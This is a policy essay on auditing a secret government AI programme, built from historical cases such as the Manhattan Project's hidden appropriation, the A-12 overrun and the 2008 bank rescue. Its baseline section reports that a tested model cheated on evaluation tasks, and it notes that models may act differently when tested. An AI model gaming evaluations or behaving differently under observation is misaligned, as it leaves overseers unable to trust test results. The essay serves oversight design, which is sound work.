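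This arrangement made one official responsible for the answer, but nobody outside the War Department could check it. Truman's committee also decided at one point to visit the Pasco site, but the department refused. When a Washington Post columnist reported in late 1943 that the committee was about to investigate a huge project in Washington State, wartime censors had the story withdrawn before it spread widely. Truman learned what the plant was for only after he became president in April 1945.

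By early 1944, the project needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, too much to take quietly from existing accounts. President Roosevelt told Stimson to brief the leaders of both parties. On 18 February, Stimson met Speaker Sam Rayburn and the two party leaders in the House, John McCormack and Joseph Martin. He brought General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, and Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science office. They described the project's history, its cost so far, the total it still needed and the likely power of the bomb. In June, Stimson and Bush gave the same briefing to four senators: Alben Barkley, Wallace White, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges.

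The seven legislators promised to get the money through without revealing its purpose. Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who traced the appropriation, described it in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Congress approved $800 million under "expediting production", and she found no real debate about it on the floor of either chamber.

The leaders could check very little of what they were told. Rayburn had never heard of Bush before the meeting, and Thomas recalled that the word "fission" was new to him. One senator received his invitation by telephone an hour beforehand, with a warning not to tell even his staff where he was going. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the leaders had an independent scientist to consult, so they had no way to judge whether the sum was reasonable or the bomb likely to work. They had also agreed to discourage other members from asking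 questions, which put them in the awkward position of helping to keep secret a programme they were meant to oversee.

Committees that asked questions learned only slightly more. In February 1945, Patterson appeared before a House subcommittee in closed session to ask for more money. He disclosed that the project had spent $1.2 billion and declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee raised no objection. By then the project employed 120,000 people, and constituents were passing on rumours of waste and expensive housing to members of Congress.

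Albert Engel, a Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, was more stubborn. He regularly inspected military sites at his own expense, and he became suspicious when the Army wouldn't let him into the one in Tennessee. On 24 February 1945 he told Patterson that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson assured him that eminent scientists supported the project and the country's most capable companies were doing the work, but said he did not know the nature of the project. The next day, Patterson advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being".

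Engel agreed not to object on the House floor, but only in return for a promised visit. In May, he and four other members of the Appropriations Committee spent two days at the Tennessee site with Groves as their guide. They returned convinced that the government had spent the money well. They had at least confirmed that the plants existed, but a guided tour could hardly show whether the plants had cost too much, and the first test of a bomb was still two months away. Engel got further than Truman mainly because he was willing to object to an appropriation that the department needed within days.

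### The A-12 aircraft

The A-12 was a stealth bomber that the US Navy wanted for its aircraft carriers. It was a special access programme from the start, so an official with a high clearance still needed specific permission to see its records. In January 1988, the Navy awarded McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a development contract with a target price of $4.379 billion and a ceiling of $4.777 billion, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). The companies would have to pay any costs above the ceiling. They were to fly the first aircraft in June 1990.

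A Pentagon office analysed contractors' own cost data to spot overruns on large contracts. Abba (2026), who was an analyst there, recalls in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that the office couldn't carry out its routine checks on the A-12 because the programme was so highly classified. It gained access on 26 March 1990, more than two years after the contract began, because Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had ordered a review of four major aircraft.

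One of Abba's colleagues read the figures that day and reported that the contract was a disaster. Gary Christle, who headed the office, checked them and concluded that costs would exceed the ceiling by at least $1 billion. The programme was also at least a year behind schedule. The companies had good systems for tracking costs, so the evidence was already in their records, but secrecy had kept the people best placed to interpret it from seeing it.

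Secrecy also disrupted ordinary paperwork. Aviation Week (1990) reported that the A-12 programme left out a performance report that Navy headquarters normally received, because the software for preparing it was on a computer at an uncleared site outside government. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991), officials passed on some information by word of mouth instead of in writing. Both practices would have left a later auditor with fewer records.

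Congress had tried to get better information through a law that required the Pentagon to send it regular cost reports on the A-12, then called the Advanced Tactical Aircraft, and on two other secret weapons (Congressional Research Service, 1989). But the reports could only be as accurate as the estimates behind them, and the Navy was still forecasting that the A-12 would stay under its ceiling.

Secrecy doesn't explain the whole failure, because some people with access foresaw the problems. A Navy cost analyst warned in 1989 that the contract could exceed its ceiling by as much as $200 million, and the programme manager replaced his estimate with a lower one. The Pentagon comptroller's staff warned that autumn of a $500 million overrun and a two-year delay, but their superiors shelved the warning.

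Even Christle's estimate didn't lead to prompt action. John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, heard it on 4 April but preferred the assurances of the Navy and the companies. General Dynamics admitted to a possible overrun of $100 million to $300 million, and McDonnell Douglas admitted to none. Officials mentioned the billion-dollar figure at briefings Cheney attended, but he told Congress on 26 April that the programme was doing well.

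In early May, the companies privately acknowledged to the programme manager that they would very probably exceed the ceiling. The manager's superior, Rear Admiral John Calvert, told him not to bring his written warning to a meeting about buying the first six production aircraft. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the Navy bought them on 31 May for $1.2 billion, although senior officials knew of serious new risks. The next day, the companies formally told the Navy that they would miss the schedule, exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb and fail to meet some specifications.

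Betti said he had discounted Christle's figures partly because he considered Christle "a new kid on the block" on the A-12. Christle had run his office for ten years and was new to this programme only because its secrecy had kept him out. Restricting access can therefore weaken an overseer's warning even after he has been let in, because managers can say they know the programme better.

The companies had a financial reason for optimism too. The government paid them as they worked, and it would have reduced those payments if anyone had formally forecast an overrun. Pentagon auditors later calculated that the government had overpaid by about $227 million. Cheney refused to bail the companies out, and the Navy cancelled the contract on 7 January 1991. According to GAO, the Pentagon had spent about $3 billion on the programme by then. The Navy wanted $1.35 billion back. GAO found that even at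 the end, the Navy expected the work to cost $7.5 billion, while the contractors expected $5.4 billion.

The Navy's inquiry concluded that the existing controls would have revealed the problems if officials had operated them properly. That is probably right about the programme's managers, who had the data and ignored it. But independent analysts exist partly because managers ignore such data, and the A-12's secrecy kept those analysts away for two years.

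### Chevaline

British governments of both main parties kept Chevaline, a large weapons project, from Parliament for most of the 1970s. It was an upgrade to the Polaris missiles on Britain's submarines, meant to get their warheads past the missile defences around Moscow. The governments paid for it out of the annual defence estimates without identifying it there. Francis Pym, the defence secretary, revealed it to the House of Commons in January 1980 and put the cost at about £1 billion, up from an estimate of £175 million in 1972. Prices in Britain roughly tripled in between, so inflation accounts for much of the increase, but the cost also rose substantially in real terms.

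In a 1982 report, the Public Accounts Committee, which examines spending on behalf of the Commons, called it unacceptable that the Ministry of Defence had told neither Parliament nor the committee about such a large project or how far its cost had risen. The committee insisted on full accountability in future, and the ministry began to give it an annual statement of the costs of major defence projects.

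Soviet planners would have learned almost nothing about how the warheads worked from a cost total, though it might have alerted them that Britain was building something expensive. Giving the figure to the committee in confidence would have avoided even that risk, and MPs could then at least have asked why the cost was rising. The A-12 is a reason not to expect too much from such a figure alone, since somebody independent also has to check it.

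### What US law requires

US law now gives Congress firmer rights than Rayburn had. Most of the rules for secret military programmes are in section 119 of title 10 of the US Code. Before the Pentagon starts a special access programme, it must notify the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers and wait 30 days. It must also send them an annual report that briefly describes each programme and gives its main milestones, cost so far and expected future cost.

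The section doesn't list failed tests, accidents or breaches among the required contents. A secret AI programme could therefore send accurate figures every year without mentioning that a model had got past its safeguards, unless the failure affected a milestone or the budget. Congress would have to add safety failures to the list.

The secretary of defense can also leave information out of the report if he decides that including it would harm national security. He must then give that information, with his reasons, to the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee, so at most a dozen members of Congress are entitled to the details of these "waived" programmes. They have a legal right to information that congressional leaders received as a favour in 1944, but they may still be unable to evaluate it.

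Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained of this problem in 2003 after the White House briefed him on a secret surveillance programme. In a handwritten letter to Vice President Cheney, he said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. "I feel unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities," he wrote. A legislator briefed on an advanced AI system under the same restrictions would have at least as much difficulty evaluating it.

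A law similar to section 119 covers special access programmes at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which manages the Energy Department's nuclear weapons work. That law doesn't cover the department's science offices, so a classified AI project there could fall outside both laws. The congressional committees that oversee the department could still ask questions and withhold money, but only if they knew the project existed.

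The president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. Agency heads must also report significant intelligence failures and provide material that the committees request. But they must do all this with "due regard" for protecting sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters, which gives a reluctant agency some room to delay or to brief fewer people. For covert action, meaning secret attempts to influence events abroad, the president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances.

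Building an AI model isn't covert action, and it is unclear when it would count as an intelligence activity. White House lawyers could plausibly argue that neither set of reporting rules applies to the Super Intelligence Force, even though the director of national intelligence chairs it. A founding law for an emergency programme should therefore name the committees that must receive its reports, whichever agency does the work.

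GAO's access varies too. At the Pentagon and the Energy Department, it has a right to see secret records if its staff have the necessary clearances. In the last months of the Navy's A-12 aircraft programme, for example, GAO reviewed it at a House committee's request. GAO's *Navy A-12* (1990) recommended that the Pentagon periodically give Congress up-to-date costs and requirements.

GAO has much less power over the intelligence agencies. It can't sue or issue subpoenas for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Under a 2011 directive from the director of national intelligence, agencies should generally cooperate with GAO but usually withhold information about core matters such as collection, analysis and intelligence funding. The agencies argue that the intelligence committees already oversee this work, but those committees have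 far fewer staff than GAO and little capacity to audit a programme costing billions. A president who wanted to keep GAO away from an AI programme would have a reason to place it in an intelligence agency.

### Germany's committee for secret budgets

Germany can approve secret spending in detail without showing it to the whole parliament. The public budget gives a total for each intelligence service. The Bundestag, the lower house, elects a few members of its budget committee to a smaller body, the *Vertrauensgremium* or confidential committee, which examines and approves the secret spending plans behind those totals. A small group within the Federal Court of Audit, the country's audit office, then examines how the services spent the money. It reports to both the confidential committee and the parliamentary panel that oversees the services.

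This is a better arrangement than briefing a few leaders, because the members who approve the money also hear from auditors who have read the accounts. It would be a large change for American intelligence agencies, where GAO is mostly absent. The main political weakness is that the Bundestag elects the members by majority vote, so the larger parties can keep out a smaller one they distrust. An AI programme would also need more than financial auditors, who can tell what a training run cost but not whether the resulting model is safe.

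### The double black box

Overseers with full access might still not understand the system in front of them. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, develops this worry in *The Double Black Box* (2025). Her subject is mainly how security agencies use AI, for instance in choosing military targets or conducting cyber operations. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

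1. Security agencies do much of their work in secret, so the public, the courts and most legislators can't see it.
2. Many AI systems are opaque, and even their developers can't fully explain why they produce a particular output.
3. Agencies are beginning to rely on such systems for decisions with grave consequences.
4. The usual substitutes for public scrutiny, such as intelligence committees, inspectors general and agency lawyers, depend on officials who can explain what they did and why.
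5. Officials who relied on an opaque system can't fully give that explanation.

She concludes that secrecy and opacity together make it harder to ensure that agencies act lawfully and competently and can justify their decisions.

One could reply that people are opaque too. A general may not know why he trusted one report over another, and nobody can rerun his decision a thousand times with small changes to the facts. Testers can do this with a model and log every output. This is a good answer to the claim about opacity only if the overseers or someone they trust can run the tests. In a secret programme, the agency may be the only one allowed to run them. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use.

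Another reply is that overseers have always supervised technology they don't understand, but tests of a frontier model's behaviour are much harder to interpret than cost data. Christle's office found the A-12's overrun without expertise in the composite materials that were causing much of the trouble, because cost data has a settled meaning and anyone trained to read it can see that a contract is over its ceiling. An auditor of a frontier model might have every test result, and honest engineers to explain them, and still not know whether the model is safe to use.

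A sceptic could also argue that secrecy causes nearly all the damage and opacity adds little. This seems right for spending, but Deeks has the stronger case on safety, because giving overseers access would solve only part of the problem.

Her argument needs some adjustment for a programme that builds AI. Developers spend much of their time studying their models, so they can usually explain more about them than an official who only uses them. But developers may not know what a model can do until they have trained it, so an honest briefing before the money is spent would have to leave important questions open.

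Deeks has suggested that Congress regulate the riskiest national security uses of AI somewhat as it regulates covert action, by requiring high-level approval and notice to Congress. Notice would help, but Rockefeller's letter shows how little it can achieve by itself. The committees would also need their own technical staff, with clearances and the right to have tests run on the model.

### The case for secrecy

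A government has good reasons to keep parts of an AI programme secret. The most valuable secret is probably a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. A thief who copies them gets most of the model's abilities without paying for the training, and the owner can't take them back. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, identifies 38 ways an attacker might steal them. Stolen weights are easier to use than a stolen design for a nuclear bomb was, because the thief needs only enough computers to run them, rather than a country with enormous plants to make uranium or plutonium.

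Other details are worth protecting too, including the record of a system's weaknesses. News of a breakthrough could also prompt a rival to speed up. The Manhattan Project's leaders feared that Germany would accelerate its own work if it learned of theirs. The National Counterintelligence Center records no evidence of German espionage against the project during the war, which is consistent with Germany not having learned the secret.

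Secrecy did not keep the Manhattan Project from the Soviet Union. Soviet agents were obtaining information from the project's laboratory at Berkeley by early 1943, about two years before Truman learned about the bomb. They later got their most useful material from Los Alamos, where American counterintelligence discovered the spying only after the war. Their sources there included the physicist Klaus Fuchs and an Army sergeant, David Greenglass, who both had access through their work.

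This suggests that keeping Congress ignorant did little to stop spies, but too few legislators knew the secret for their record of keeping it to prove much. One of the seven informed members may also have leaked it. Rayburn recalled seeing him with a reporter who had apparently just learned about the hidden money. Rayburn asked the reporter not to publish, and he didn't.

Even so, a few careful auditors would have added little to the risk in a project with 120,000 workers. The project had more than 1,500 "leaks" during the war, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Investigators traced most of the leaks they uncovered to carelessness or ignorance. The best argument against auditors is that most workers saw only a small part of the project, while an auditor might see all of it and so become an unusually attractive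 target for spies. This is a reason to limit what each auditor can take away, and perhaps to divide the work among several, but hardly a reason to have no auditors.

The project's managers accepted far larger risks for people they thought would help build the bomb. In July 1943, Groves ordered his staff to clear the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer despite security officers' concerns about his past Communist associations, because he considered him "absolutely essential to the project". The decision may well have been right, but it shows how "need to know" works when managers decide who needs to know. They will immediately see why an engineer needs access, because the work stops without it, but may never see why an auditor does.

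Secrecy inside a programme can also hinder its work. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that strict limits on sharing information had delayed the bomb by 18 months, because researchers in separate compartments hadn't combined what they knew. Groves thought the limits had improved efficiency by keeping people to their own tasks. Szilard was a fierce critic of the policy, and nobody can test his figure. But James Franck, a physicist who accepted that the secrecy had been necessary, also thought it had wasted talent and time. In an AI programme, similar limits could prevent one team from learning that another had already seen the same fault.

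Overseers can do most of their work without the secrets most useful to a thief, such as a copy of the model weights. They need costs, test results and records of failures, which they could read at a secure site without taking anything away. They could also ask staff there to run further tests while they watched. Some technical details would still be too sensitive for more than a few overseers to see. The total cost is much less sensitive, and there seems to be little reason to keep the number of serious failures from a cleared auditor.

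The programme's managers shouldn't have the final say over who gets this access. Patterson could put Engel off for more than a year because the War Department controlled both the secret and access to it. Congress could require the programme to admit named GAO staff within a fixed number of days after they receive clearance. If the managers objected to someone on security grounds, they would have to give the committees their reasons in writing and accept a substitute with the same access.

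## Auditing while the money is being spent

Once auditors have their clearances, they need to keep pace with the programme. An ordinary audit starts after the accounts close, when the money has been spent and some of the people who spent it have changed jobs. In a concurrent audit, the auditors examine spending as it happens, so their findings can still change it.

### How a concurrent audit works

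The auditors' first job is to get a written baseline of what the programme promises before the large payments begin. They check that the promises are specific enough to test, and they keep their own copy because managers under pressure may revise a promise to match the result.

The auditors then trace the money from the appropriation through the agency and its contractors to the contractors' suppliers. At each stage they compare the contract price, the invoice and the evidence that the goods arrived. For a data centre, that evidence might be the serial numbers on the machines and a log showing that they are running.

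Nobody can check every payment in a large programme, so auditors usually examine all the biggest ones and a random sample of the rest. If 2 percent of the smaller invoices are faulty, a random sample of *n* invoices will contain at least one faulty one with probability

*1 − 0.98ⁿ*

This passes 95 percent at 149 invoices, which is manageable even for a small team.

GAO's *Plan Needed to Meet Statutory Requirements for Clean Energy Demonstration Projects* (2026) is a recent example of an audit done while the money was being spent. The auditors found that an Energy Department office had approved only six of 36 invoices from seven recipients within its 30-day limit. Seven recipients can't represent about 100 projects, so GAO also surveyed recipients more widely. Of the 36 survey respondents who had submitted invoices, 15 said that payments had been late.

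Correct invoices can still add up to a failing project. To judge progress, auditors can use "earned value", the kind of analysis that let Christle's office forecast the A-12 overrun. Each piece of work has a share of the budget, and the project earns that share when the work is finished. Suppose a computing site has a budget of $4 billion. After a year, the builders should have finished half of it for $2 billion, but they have finished 40 percent and spent $2.2 billion. The finished work has a planned value of only $1.6 billion. If the rest goes no better,

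*forecast cost = budget × money spent ÷ value earned = $4 billion × 2.2 ÷ 1.6 = $5.5 billion*

An overseer who saw only the spending would think that the project was 10 percent over budget. The forecast overrun is almost 40 percent.

How often the auditors report determines how much money leaves before a warning arrives. A fault arises, on average, halfway between two reports, so

*money spent before a warning = monthly spending × (half the reporting interval + time to check and publish)*

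If a programme spends $500 million a month and its auditors need a month to check and publish, reporting every two months would mean that an average of about $1 billion is spent between a problem arising and the auditors reporting it. Annual reporting would raise that average to $3.5 billion.

The last step is to follow up, but the agency and its auditors may disagree about whether a fault is fixed. The Department of Energy's *GAO-IG Act Required Reporting* lists 111 GAO reports and 45 inspector general reports that, in the auditors' view, still needed action on 1 October 2025. The department marks many of the recommendations in them as closed, including two from GAO on how its nuclear security arm buys supercomputers, which it says it dealt with in June 2025. GAO may not have checked that work yet. But the department also lists two recommendations on carbon capture as "closed" while describing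 its corrective work as "ongoing", so a committee should count a fault as fixed only when the auditors agree.

Concurrent audits have drawbacks. Managers must answer questions in their busiest months, and auditors who see half-finished work may report faults that the engineers were about to fix. An auditor who helped design a control may also be reluctant to criticise it later. Auditors who wait until the money has been spent avoid most of these problems and have the great advantage of knowing how things turned out. They can help recover some money and improve the next programme, but they are too late to stop a bad contract in this one.

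### The 2008 bank rescue

In October 2008, during the banking crisis, Congress allowed the Treasury to commit up to $700 billion to rescuing banks and other firms. The same law imposed unusually frequent oversight. GAO had to report at least every 60 days. A new special inspector general reported every quarter and could issue subpoenas, carry out searches and make arrests. A five-member congressional panel, first chaired by Elizabeth Warren, reported every 30 days and could hold hearings but not issue subpoenas.

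Spending still outpaced oversight. By GAO's first report, on 2 December, the Treasury had put about $150 billion into 52 institutions, and the special inspector general hadn't yet taken office. GAO warned that the Treasury couldn't adequately monitor how the banks used the money. The Treasury argued that a bank couldn't separate public money from the rest of its funds. Neil Barofsky, the special inspector general, still wrote to more than 350 recipients in early 2009 to ask how they had used the money, and most could describe it. The Treasury began collecting monthly lending figures, first from the largest banks and later from the others.

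Barofsky's office also prevented a loss. The Treasury had approved $553 million for Colonial Bank on condition that the bank raised $300 million from private investors. Investigators discovered that the private investment was a sham, and the Treasury never paid. An audit after payment could only have tried to recover the money from a bank that failed in August 2009.

The congressional panel showed both the value and the limits of judging a programme early. In February 2009, it concluded that the Treasury had paid $254 billion in its ten largest purchases for assets worth about $176 billion. This contradicted the Treasury's assurance that it was paying roughly what the assets were worth. Yet the government eventually got back more from its bank investments than it had put in, so legislators who took the $78 billion gap as a forecast of the final loss would have been badly wrong. The panel's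 estimate may still have been right, because the Treasury could overpay at the prices of the day and profit when the banks recovered.

### The 2020 pandemic relief law

Congress reused much of this design in March 2020, in a pandemic relief law worth about $2.2 trillion. A special inspector general and a five-seat congressional commission oversaw a $500 billion lending fund. A committee of existing inspectors general, the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, oversaw the whole response and could issue subpoenas. GAO had to report within 90 days and then every two months for the first year.

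On 30 March, the head of the inspectors general's council chose Glenn Fine, the Pentagon's acting inspector general, to chair the committee. About a week later, President Trump gave Fine's Pentagon post to someone else. The law required the chair to be an inspector general, so Fine could no longer serve, and Trump did not need to dismiss him from the committee itself. Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, took over and the committee kept working, which is an advantage of building an oversight body from many existing offices. But a founding law for an AI programme should let a chair finish the term even if the president removes the chair from their other job.

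The congressional commission's weakness was that it never had a chair. The Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader never agreed on one, as the appointment required.

The overseers' greatest difficulty was speed. The first $349 billion for small business loans ran out in 13 days in April, but GAO did not publish its first report until late June, when it warned that the loans had few safeguards against fraud. In 2023, the Small Business Administration's inspector general estimated that more than $200 billion in loans from two pandemic programmes was potentially fraudulent. The agency's managers put likely fraud at about $36 billion. Reports every 60 or 90 days could not have protected money that left within a fortnight, so the agency needed checks that worked before each payment.

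GAO's June report also disclosed that the Treasury and the tax service had sent about $1.4 billion in relief payments to dead people, a fault that took the auditors three months to find. Congress gave the Treasury temporary access to fuller death records that December, but took more than five years to make the access permanent. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists the permanent law among its achievements.

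### Operation Warp Speed

The US health and defence departments launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to develop and manufacture Covid-19 vaccines. It resembles an emergency AI programme more closely than a bank rescue does, since the government was paying for technology that didn't yet exist. It had no special overseer, but GAO examined it as part of its work on the pandemic.

Some of that work was very timely. In November 2020, GAO recommended that the Food and Drug Administration publish its scientific reviews when it authorised a vaccine or treatment for emergency use. The agency announced that same day that it would do so, and it authorised the first vaccine in December. In February 2021, GAO reported that the companies with authorised vaccines had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January, about 32 percent of the 200 million due by the end of March. It attributed the companies'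 difficulties to limited factory capacity, shortages of materials and a lack of trained workers. The auditors could measure the shortfall two months before the deadline because the contracts specified how many doses were due and by when.

The form of the contracts made Operation Warp Speed harder to oversee. The government often used "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from most federal purchasing rules, including many on pricing and patents. Officials like them because they are quick and attract firms that otherwise avoid government work. NPR reported in September 2020 that about $6 billion in Warp Speed funding had gone through an intermediary, Advanced Technology International, a non-profit company that manages groups of defence contractors. Public spending records named the intermediary as the recipient, while the vaccine makers' terms were in sub-agreements. The public got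 some of these only later, with passages blacked out.

GAO reported in July 2021 that agencies had committed at least $12.5 billion to the pandemic response through other transaction agreements. The health department had recorded some of these as ordinary contracts, so a researcher searching for other transaction agreements would have missed them. The law generally requires Pentagon prototype agreements above $5 million to include a clause that lets GAO examine the participants' records. But it exempts some firms with little other government business, and officials can waive the clause if they tell Congress.

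The Pentagon already buys AI through other transaction agreements. In June 2025 it used one to hire OpenAI for up to $200 million. An emergency programme could keep the speed of these agreements while requiring every intermediary to publish who finally receives the money and how much, and to extend GAO's right of access to each supplier.

| | 2008 bank rescue | 2020 pandemic relief | Operation Warp Speed |
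|---|---|---|---|
| How often overseers reported | Panel every 30 days, GAO every 60, special inspector general quarterly | Commission every 30 days, GAO after 90 days and then every two months, special inspector general quarterly | No timetable of its own |
| Strongest powers | Subpoena, search and arrest | Subpoena, and data shared among inspectors general | GAO's access to records, weaker below the intermediary |
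| Clearest result | Stopped a $553 million payment | Exposed $1.4 billion in payments to dead people | Measured the shortfall in doses before the deadline |
| Main weakness | About $150 billion had gone before the first GAO report | Lost one chair, never had another, and much of the money left first | Terms hard to see |

The bank rescue had the best arrangement of the three because its overseers were appointed separately and had different skills, and one could investigate crimes. An AI programme should also write quantities and dates into its contracts, as Warp Speed did, because frequent audits are of limited use if there are no firm commitments to check.

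### Missile defence without a stable baseline

In January 2002, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld exempted the US Missile Defense Agency from the Pentagon's normal rules for setting requirements and buying weapons. He wanted a working defence quickly, and the exemption probably saved time. By the end of 2004 the agency had interceptors in the ground in Alaska.

A normal large weapons programme must set a baseline before full development begins, and the Pentagon must tell Congress if the cost of each unit rises by 15 percent or more. The Missile Defense Agency instead planned its work in two-year blocks and could move tasks from one block to the next. GAO, which Congress had asked to review the programme every year, found in 2007 that the first block had delivered less than planned and cost at least $1 billion more. GAO couldn't give the block's full cost because the agency had deferred some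 of the work and its cost to later blocks.

In a simplified example, an agency plans to build ten interceptors in one block for $1 billion. It builds eight, spends the whole $1 billion and moves the other two into the next block. The first block appears to be on budget, although each interceptor has cost 25 percent more than planned. If the agency then rewrites the next block's target to include the two extra interceptors, that block may also appear to be on target.

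GAO could still count interceptors, report failed tests and say whether a particular contract was over budget. But it couldn't say how far the whole system was over budget, because the agency had never committed to a fixed cost. Congress pressed for proper baselines, and the agency produced its first full set in 2010. For several years afterwards, GAO found that the cost figures were unreliable or that what they covered had changed too much to allow comparison, and by 2014 the agency had spent about $98 billion.

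The agency had a fair reason to want flexibility, since nobody can plan an unproven technology ten years ahead. An AI programme will have the same reason, and its plans may go out of date within months. Managers should therefore be free to set a new baseline, provided they keep the original alongside it and explain the change to the audit office. If they postpone work, they should move its cost to the later date too, so that the delay isn't counted as a saving.

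### A baseline for an AI programme

No government has published a baseline for a programme of this kind. A useful one would probably cover computing power, the cost of training runs, security and tested capability. The numbers below are invented, except for METR's test results.

Computing power is the easiest thing to audit if the baseline counts usable hours instead of chips bought. Suppose a programme promises 100,000 chips that are available 90 percent of the time, which would provide 194.4 million chip-hours over a 90-day quarter. If suppliers install only 80,000 chips, and power cuts and faults reduce availability to 75 percent, the programme gets 129.6 million chip-hours, or two-thirds of the promised computing power, despite having 80 percent of the chips. Auditors can check the hours against electricity bills and machine logs, which managers would find hard to falsify together.

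The reported cost of a training run depends on what managers count. A run that needs 50 million chip-hours at $2 an hour costs $100 million. If the engineers first abandoned three attempts that used another 25 million chip-hours, the model cost $150 million in total, before salaries and data. Managers could defend either figure. The baseline should count failed attempts and list them separately, or their cost may disappear into a general research budget, much as missile defence work disappeared into later blocks. Engineers shouldn't be penalised for stopping a bad run early, since that saves money.

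Security milestones need to come before the work they protect. RAND's report on securing model weights describes five security levels, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. A baseline could require a site to reach the fourth level by December. But if training finishes in September, the weights will sit at a less secure site for three months, and a thief needs to copy them only once. It would be safer to bar any training run above a stated size until an outside team has tested the site. Managers will dislike this rule because it makes security delays visible in the schedule.

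Tested capability is what the programme exists to produce, and it is the weakest part of the baseline. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR gives the model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve of roughly this form:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)ᵇ)*

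When the task length equals the time horizon, the chance of success is one half. The exponent *b* sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. A strong model succeeds at nearly all the short tasks, so the estimate depends heavily on a small number of long ones.

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. The model's estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours under the strictest way of scoring the cheating, 71 hours under another, and more than 270 hours under the most lenient. The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest, though only the scoring differed. METR had warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two higher estimates are also outside the range it considered reliable.

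Suppose a government had promised a model with a 50-hour horizon by June. Depending on the scoring rule, these results would show that the programme had missed its target by more than three-quarters, met it comfortably or beaten it more than fivefold. Even after confirming every log entry, an auditor would have no basis for choosing between these verdicts unless the baseline had fixed the rule beforehand. Managers who could choose the rule afterwards would be strongly tempted to use the highest figure when asking for money and the lowest when asked about danger.

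Fixing the rule early would stop that, but it wouldn't make the measurement sound. Overseers might do better to require all the scores and use them for different purposes. The strict score is the better guide to whether the public got what it paid for, since a customer can't rely on results obtained by cheating. The lenient score is a sensible precaution for security decisions, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it without cheating. Neither score should trigger a bonus payment. Congress can reasonably hold managers to promises about chips, costs and locks, but it should treat promised capability as a forecast.

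### The auditors' own condition

An office that oversees spending from inside an agency can lose most of its staff within months, as happened at the Energy Department office whose invoices GAO sampled. The department set up that office, the Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations, in 2021 to manage large projects, for which Congress provided about $27 billion. By November 2025, the office had committed more than $18 billion to about 100 of them. GAO found that its staff fell from 285 to 42 between January and June 2025, mostly because people accepted the government's offer of deferred resignation.

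Everyone on the team that did independent assessments left. The office's policy required such an assessment before construction began on any project receiving more than $100 million. Most of the money is usually spent during construction. A separate advisory board on large projects last met in October 2024. Another Energy Department office agreed to take over the assessments if it got more people and money, but it had lost about 60 percent of its staff and had not begun by December 2025. The department also ended a contract for a system meant to provide live data on every project.

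The office kept processing invoices, though often late. Recipients complain when payments stop, but nobody outside the office is likely to notice a missing assessment. A committee that asked only whether the office was still functioning might have received a reassuring and fairly accurate answer.

The department had announced that it would terminate 35 projects worth up to $6.4 billion, so the office may need fewer than the 351 people it once planned for. But GAO couldn't judge how the department had chosen those projects, because it received no analysis showing how they fell short of the department's standards. The department has a poor record on similar projects. In 2021, GAO found that it had spent nearly $472 million on four coal facilities that were never built, after officials bypassed controls meant to limit the loss. The department, which also leads the Genesis Mission, accepted GAO's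 recommendation to write a plan for managing the clean energy projects, but GAO lists the recommendation as open.

Inspectors general have also become weaker. Trump dismissed 17 of them in January 2025, and eight sued, including the Pentagon's. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found that he had broken the law by failing to give Congress notice and reasons, but she declined to reinstate the eight, according to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*. She reasoned that he could lawfully remove them again 30 days after notifying Congress. By the time of the ruling, he had nominated replacements at five of the agencies, and the Senate had confirmed one.

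Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* explains that Reyes left other legal questions open until the Supreme Court ruled on the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. Whatever the final outcome, her decision suggests that the notice requirement gives Congress 30 days to object but offers the inspector general little practical protection. An AI programme that relied mainly on an inspector general for oversight would therefore depend on someone the president could replace within a month.

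GAO's head, the comptroller general, is much harder to remove. According to David Walker, a former comptroller general quoted in Marketplace's *Here's why you should care who leads the Government Accountability Office* (2026), removal takes impeachment or a joint resolution of Congress for one of a few specific reasons. But the post has had no permanent holder since December 2025, when Gene Dodaro retired and Orice Williams Brown became acting head. In November 2026, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office. A Senate committee approved him 8 to 7 along party lines on 1 December, but the full Senate has not voted yet, according to FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*.

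The law provides for a ten-member commission to send the president at least three names. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, said the commission never met. Walker called the process illegal. Senator James Lankford, a Republican who supports Ueland, thought the White House had followed the letter of the law but was less sure it had followed the spirit, according to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*.

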